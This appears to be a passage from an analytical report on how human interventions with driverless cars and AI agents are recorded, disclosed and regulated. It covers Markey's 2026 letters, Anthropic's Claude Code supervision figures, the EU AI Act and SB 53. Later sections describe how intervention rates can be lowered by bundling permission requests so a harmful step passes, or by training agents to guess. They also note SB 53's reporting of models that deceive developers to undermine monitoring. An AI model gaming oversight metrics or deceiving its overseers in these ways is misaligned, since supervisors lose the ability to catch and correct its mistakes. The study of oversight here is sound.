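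A penalty for omitting an event deters a company only if the chance of discovery is high enough. If the company saves $100,000 by omitting the event and faces a fine of $1.5 million, the expected fine exceeds the saving once the chance of discovery is above about 7%. The chance is surely higher than that for a serious crash on a city street, but it may be close to zero for an unreported takeover unless the regulator audits the cars' logs.

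### How better records can delay a takeover

Making takeovers harder to hide improves the records, but it can also lead supervisors to take over later. In the earlier model of the takeover threshold, a driver waits longer if a report will count against her. If she can easily hide the takeover, she has less reason to wait.

Let h be the cost she expects from hiding a takeover, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. She reports only if the reporting cost r is lower than h, so a takeover costs her whichever of the two is smaller:

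p* = (c + the smaller of r and h) / L

The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with c at 1 and L at 100, and no penalty for missed interventions.

| Arrangement | r | h | In the record? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers count against her and are easy to hide | 4 | 0.5 | No | 1.5% |
| The same, with a heavy penalty for hiding them | 4 | 6 | Yes | 5% |
| The same, with automatic recording | 4 | Cannot hide | Yes | 5% |
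| Protection, with a small penalty for hiding | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes | 1.1% |
| Protection, with automatic recording | 0.1 | Cannot hide | Yes | 1.1% |

With automatic recording or a heavy penalty alone, every takeover is recorded, but the driver waits until the risk reaches 5% instead of 1.5%. If the risk doubles every half second, she acts almost a second later. Protection produces the same complete record without the delay. Even with protection, she needs a small incentive to report, such as Denmark's fine for not reporting, because the form takes time to fill in.

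The railway interviews are consistent with part of this model, since crews who no longer feared discipline told managers about damaged switches. But the derailment studies and the Danish figures cover what people did after an event, so the predicted change in when drivers take over remains untested. A company about to install automatic recording could test it by first promising a randomly chosen half of its drivers that it will never hold a takeover against them. If the model is right, the drivers without that promise should take over later than they did before recording began.

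## Remote assistants and people supervising AI agents

When a driverless car sends a remote assistant a request for advice, or a programmer stops an AI system partway through a task, software usually records the event automatically. The companies that run these systems therefore hold detailed records of interventions and mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

### What a remote assistant does

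Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared a remote assistant's job with that of a dispatcher who advises human truck drivers. Aurora's driverless trucks request help with situations such as an unusual road closure, and follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to do something safe on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

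Waymo's assistants work from a shared pool. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, and the system passes it to a free assistant certified for that type of problem. She might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the car can reject her advice. She then waits for a request from another car. According to Waymo's letter to Ed Markey, a US senator who questioned the companies in early 2026, a car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed without it.

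A test driver decides when to take over, but a remote assistant normally acts only after the car sends a request. The software therefore largely determines when the assistant steps in. An assistant who would have recognised a danger can't help if no request comes.

Some remote staff can do more than advise. Tesla's letter describes staff who can nudge a robotaxi forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

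### Why advice is hard to count

Suppose a company's cars send 1,000 requests in a day. In 800 cases, the car resolves the problem before anyone replies. Assistants answer the other 200, and in 120 of those they approve what the car was planning. They suggest something different in the remaining 80, and the car rejects ten of these. The company could truthfully report 1,000 requests, 200 answers or 70 changes of plan.

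Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an assistant answers. A count of requests would therefore mostly measure how readily the cars request help, while a count of changed plans would leave out cases where an assistant confirmed a plan that the car would otherwise have dropped.

Percentages can also mislead. In one of the few figures in the companies' replies, Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional offered this as evidence that its cars had become better at getting around obstacles. But if there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles, the same drop could mean either that the other 100 stayed constant and the total fell to about 106, or that the number about obstacles stayed at 900 and the total rose to 15,000.

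Staffing levels also leave it unclear how often assistants answer requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a fleet of some 3,000 robotaxis, which is about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo provides roughly 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for each hour an assistant is on duty. Assistants would answer nearly one request per trip if each answer took 30 seconds and they were busy a quarter of the time, but only one for every 11 trips if each answer took two minutes and they were busy a tenth of the time.

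### Seven companies and one unanswered question

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. He asked, among other things, how often their vehicles used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of the sessions led a person to change the vehicle's driving plan. Answers to both would have removed much of the ambiguity. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published on 31 March, reported that no company had disclosed how often its assistants stepped in.

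| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Answer on how often they help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Said only that the frequency varies |
| May Mobility | No | Called the figure confidential and potentially misleading |
| Motional | No | Gave the share of interactions about obstacles, without a total |
| Nuro | No | Gave no figure, citing security, privacy and trade secrets |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Left out the question |
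| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Called the figure confidential but said requests per mile had fallen |
| Zoox | No | Gave no figure |

The companies evidently have the data. Waymo said it logs every interaction and tracks requests by city and time of day. Aurora links each recorded session to the assistant's user ID, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens for whole shifts. With these records, a regulator would not need to rely on anyone's memory or willingness to report.

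Waymo argued that publishing the rate would show competitors its engineering progress and expansion plans. It also considered the raw number of requests irrelevant to how well the cars drive. May Mobility wrote in its letter that its rate changes quickly and that the industry has no standard way of measuring it, so people would draw false comparisons.

The concern about comparisons is reasonable, since California's former disengagement count had the same problem. But withholding the figures doesn't fix that problem, whereas a common definition would. The argument about competition is harder to judge from outside. Waymo published its disengagement rate for years and presented it as a sign of progress, so an intervention rate is not always too sensitive to release. Still, a rate for its commercial service could reveal more about its costs than a rate for test cars did.

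In arguing for disclosure, Markey says the public can't judge a company's claims about autonomy without knowing how much human help its cars receive. His staff thought this was especially important for Tesla because its remote workers can drive the cars. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) acknowledged that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard.

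That acknowledgement complicates his argument. If people treat every request for help as evidence that a car is not really autonomous, companies will want their cars to request help less often. Engineers could lower the published rate by improving the software, or by having the cars proceed at lower levels of certainty. Test drivers under similar pressure might wait longer before taking over, but a company could make the same change across a whole driverless fleet with a software update.

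The frequency of requests is also a poor measure of the quality of the advice. Markey's staff cited an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that correctly requested help from a remote assistant, relied on the incorrect information it received, and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A count of requests would not distinguish this session from any other.

Markey also asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla skipped the question. Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with regulators, which leave out near misses. This question was arguably more important than the one about frequency, because the answers would have shown where human advice had gone wrong.

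A confidential filing to NHTSA would address much of the companies' objection. Waymo objected to giving such details, without legal protection, in a letter Markey might publish, and Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. The regulator could then use a common definition to compare companies and publish totals for the industry. Markey's office said he was preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

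### How the assistants themselves are judged

Even without a public count, companies monitor remote assistants closely. Waymo measures the accuracy of their answers and how long they take. Motional also measures how long they take to connect to a car and resolve the request. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, while May Mobility counsels assistants and can dismiss them if serious problems continue.

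An assistant who is short of time may find it easiest to approve the plan the car has proposed. Measuring accuracy as well as speed should discourage this, provided reviewers also check approvals that caused no trouble. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests, which is a good way to find these. The letters contain no evidence of whether assistants approve plans too readily.

Aurora's staff can report fatigue and safety concerns without fear of retaliation, similar to the non-punitive systems in aviation. Fatigue matters because Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

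### What California asks about remote staff

California's 2026 rules regulate remote drivers and assistants much more closely than they regulate how much help these workers give. Both must meet licensing and training standards, according to the California DMV. In response to industry comments, the agency also changed its definitions of the two jobs to match SAE's engineering standard.

If a remote assistant frees a stuck car with advice alone, the company probably doesn't have to report the incident as an immobilisation. Neither the DMV's announcement nor the summary by Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, lists the number of remote assistance requests among the data companies must report.

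The DMV could still learn of some assistants' mistakes through police notices. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the company, which must respond within 72 hours. An officer who saw a car pass a school bus illegally could therefore start an inquiry. But an officer has to see the offence, and an assistant's bad advice does not always lead to one.

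### When owners do the counting

Tesla owners who use the company's driver-assistance software have built a public tracker of its failures. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) described it as the most sophisticated public source of its kind. Drivers record problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later. In July 2025, the tracker showed about one critical disengagement every 340 miles for the software version then in use.

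These drivers contribute voluntarily, and they may be more interested in the software, or more annoyed by it, than other owners. They may also be more likely to record an eventful trip than a dull one. Suppose owners drive 100,000 miles and have 100 critical disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. Each disengagement happens on a separate ten-mile trip, and the owners record all 100 of those trips but only a third of the remaining 99,000 miles. The tracker then contains 100 disengagements in 34,000 miles, or one every 340 miles, which makes the software look about three times worse than it is.

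Enthusiastic owners could cause the opposite error by leaving out embarrassing failures. The tracker also recognises its top contributors each week, which encourages people to record more trips but probably does little to make those trips representative. If the same kinds of people keep contributing in the same way, the tracker can still show whether a new version is better than the last one. It is less useful for estimating the true rate or for comparing Tesla with another company.

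Tesla's own disengagement data could help check the tracker, but according to Hetzner, Elon Musk has refused to share it. The company instead publishes the number of miles driven per crash, which was 7.44 million for the first quarter of 2025. That figure depends on drivers stepping in before a collision, so it measures the software and its supervisors together.

Hetzner also described an intervention that became public by chance, when a passenger posted about it online. A Tesla robotaxi in Austin tried to cross a railway line as a train approached, and the safety monitor in the car stopped it. A count of crashes would not include this near miss, but a regulator would want to know about it.

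### What counts as an intervention with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through software tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. People can supervise it by approving each action beforehand, watching it work or checking the result. Their interventions leave different traces. A user may refuse an agent's request for permission, interrupt it while it is working, or correct it by telling it to change what it has done. In an escalation, the agent stops and asks a person to decide.

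The same mistake by an agent can be recorded as a refused permission, an interruption or a later correction. Suppose an agent is about to delete a file that the user needs. If the agent must ask before every action, she refuses permission. If she has told it to proceed without asking, she might notice and interrupt it, or find out later and tell it to restore the file. A company that publishes only interruptions would count just one of these three cases.

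Frequent permission requests are also a poor measure of supervision. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. The agents may be making mostly sensible requests, or users may have stopped reading them. Simon Willison, a software developer, argues that making people click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, because they tire of confirming. Doctors who face dozens of trivial drug alerts a day have a similar problem.

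### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how people supervise agents. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic divides the work into turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. New users let the agent take every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

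This is plausible, but longer turns could also explain the difference. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn of average length, and the chance per minute stays the same, the chance of interrupting a turn rises to 9% when turns become about 1.8 times as long. Experienced users may set the agent longer tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could account for some of the rise. Measuring interruptions per hour of work would help distinguish closer supervision from longer turns.

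Users often interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic used its AI model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help and wanted to continue alone. Counting all of these as failures would be like counting a test driver's takeover at the end of her shift as a failure of the car.

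On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses are escalations, and a count of user actions alone would miss them. Anthropic warns that the agent may not always stop at the right moment and may ask unnecessary questions.

Among Anthropic employees, average interventions per session fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Reporting an outcome alongside the intervention rate is good practice, because employees might also have intervened less if they had stopped checking. But the intervention figure is an average across sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged whether those tasks had succeeded.

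For customers who build their own agents on its models, Anthropic could examine only individual actions. It estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A person may have read a message without any chance to stop the action.

### Three ways to get a low rate

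As with test cars, a low intervention rate can reflect a reliable system, a trusting supervisor or an inattentive one. In each case of this invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions and the user intervenes nine times.

| Situation | Mistakes by the agent | Noticed by the user | Interventions | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, careful user | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Unreliable agent, trusting user | 45 | 18 | 9 | 36 |
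| Unreliable agent, inattentive user | 45 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

A company could tell the reliable agent from the unreliable one by reviewing a random sample of the actions that users let through. In a sample of 200, the reviewer should find about seven mistakes by the unreliable agent and usually none by the reliable one. The company could tell a trusting user from an inattentive one by checking whether the user opened the files the agent had changed before accepting the changes.

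Software suits this kind of review because people can run a program and see whether it works. Legal advice drafted by an agent is harder to check, because a reviewer may need as much expertise as the user and may make the same mistakes. Low intervention rates in law or medicine would therefore deserve more suspicion than the same rates in programming.

### When the rate becomes a measure of autonomy

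Markey wanted the rate of remote assistance because it would show how autonomous the cars are. A company selling AI agents could likewise advertise a falling intervention rate as proof that its product needs little supervision. Once customers or investors compare products by that rate, the company has an incentive to lower it by whatever means are easiest.

A company can easily lower the rate at which users refuse an agent's actions by changing how the agent asks for permission. Suppose an agent asks about 20 steps separately, and the user refuses one that is harmful. If the agent instead presents all 20 as a single plan, she may approve it because most of it looks fine. There would then be no refusals, and the harmful step would go ahead. The company could also have the agent act without asking unless the user changes the setting. Both changes can be good design because they may save users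 a lot of tedious clicking, but the lower rate would not show that the agent had improved.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and considers this an important safety property. But a measure of autonomy that treats every question as a failure gives a better score to a company that trains its agent to guess. Counting useful and unnecessary questions separately would reduce the incentive to train agents this way, though someone would have to decide which questions were useful.

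Users might also change their behaviour if their employers tracked how often they intervened. A programmer whose manager praises long stretches of unassisted work has a reason to let the agent continue when she has doubts, like a test driver whose company wants fewer takeovers. Anthropic's figures can't show whether this happens, because the company did not compare users whose managers count their interventions with users whose managers don't.

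Anthropic argues that regulators should not yet prescribe a particular form of supervision, such as approval of every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in effectively. The company has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that would slow its product down, but the evidence on alerts and confirmations supports its point. A regulator who followed this advice would still need a way to check that people step in when they should, and a low intervention rate can't establish that.

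### What AI law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse a result and stop the system. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These provisions don't require companies to report how often anyone intervened.

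The EU AI Act comes closest to recording individual supervisors in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Authorities can ask to see the logs of high-risk systems in general, so a regulator could in principle count overrides if the system had recorded them.

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident is one that has led, directly or indirectly, to death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a supervisor stops the system before any of this happens, the company has no serious incident to report.

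California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model.

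One definition does cover a type of near miss. A developer must report, even if nobody was hurt, a model that deceives the developer to undermine its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to provoke it. It is also far too narrow to cover the ordinary cases in which a user stops an agent from making a damaging mistake.

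Both laws mainly count harm, so a supervisor who steps in early usually keeps an event out of the reports. Like the international count of reactor shutdowns that included only automatic scrams, the laws give her no reason to hesitate. But regulators learn little about how much safety depends on her, because a company whose staff prevented a serious accident every week might never have to file an incident report.
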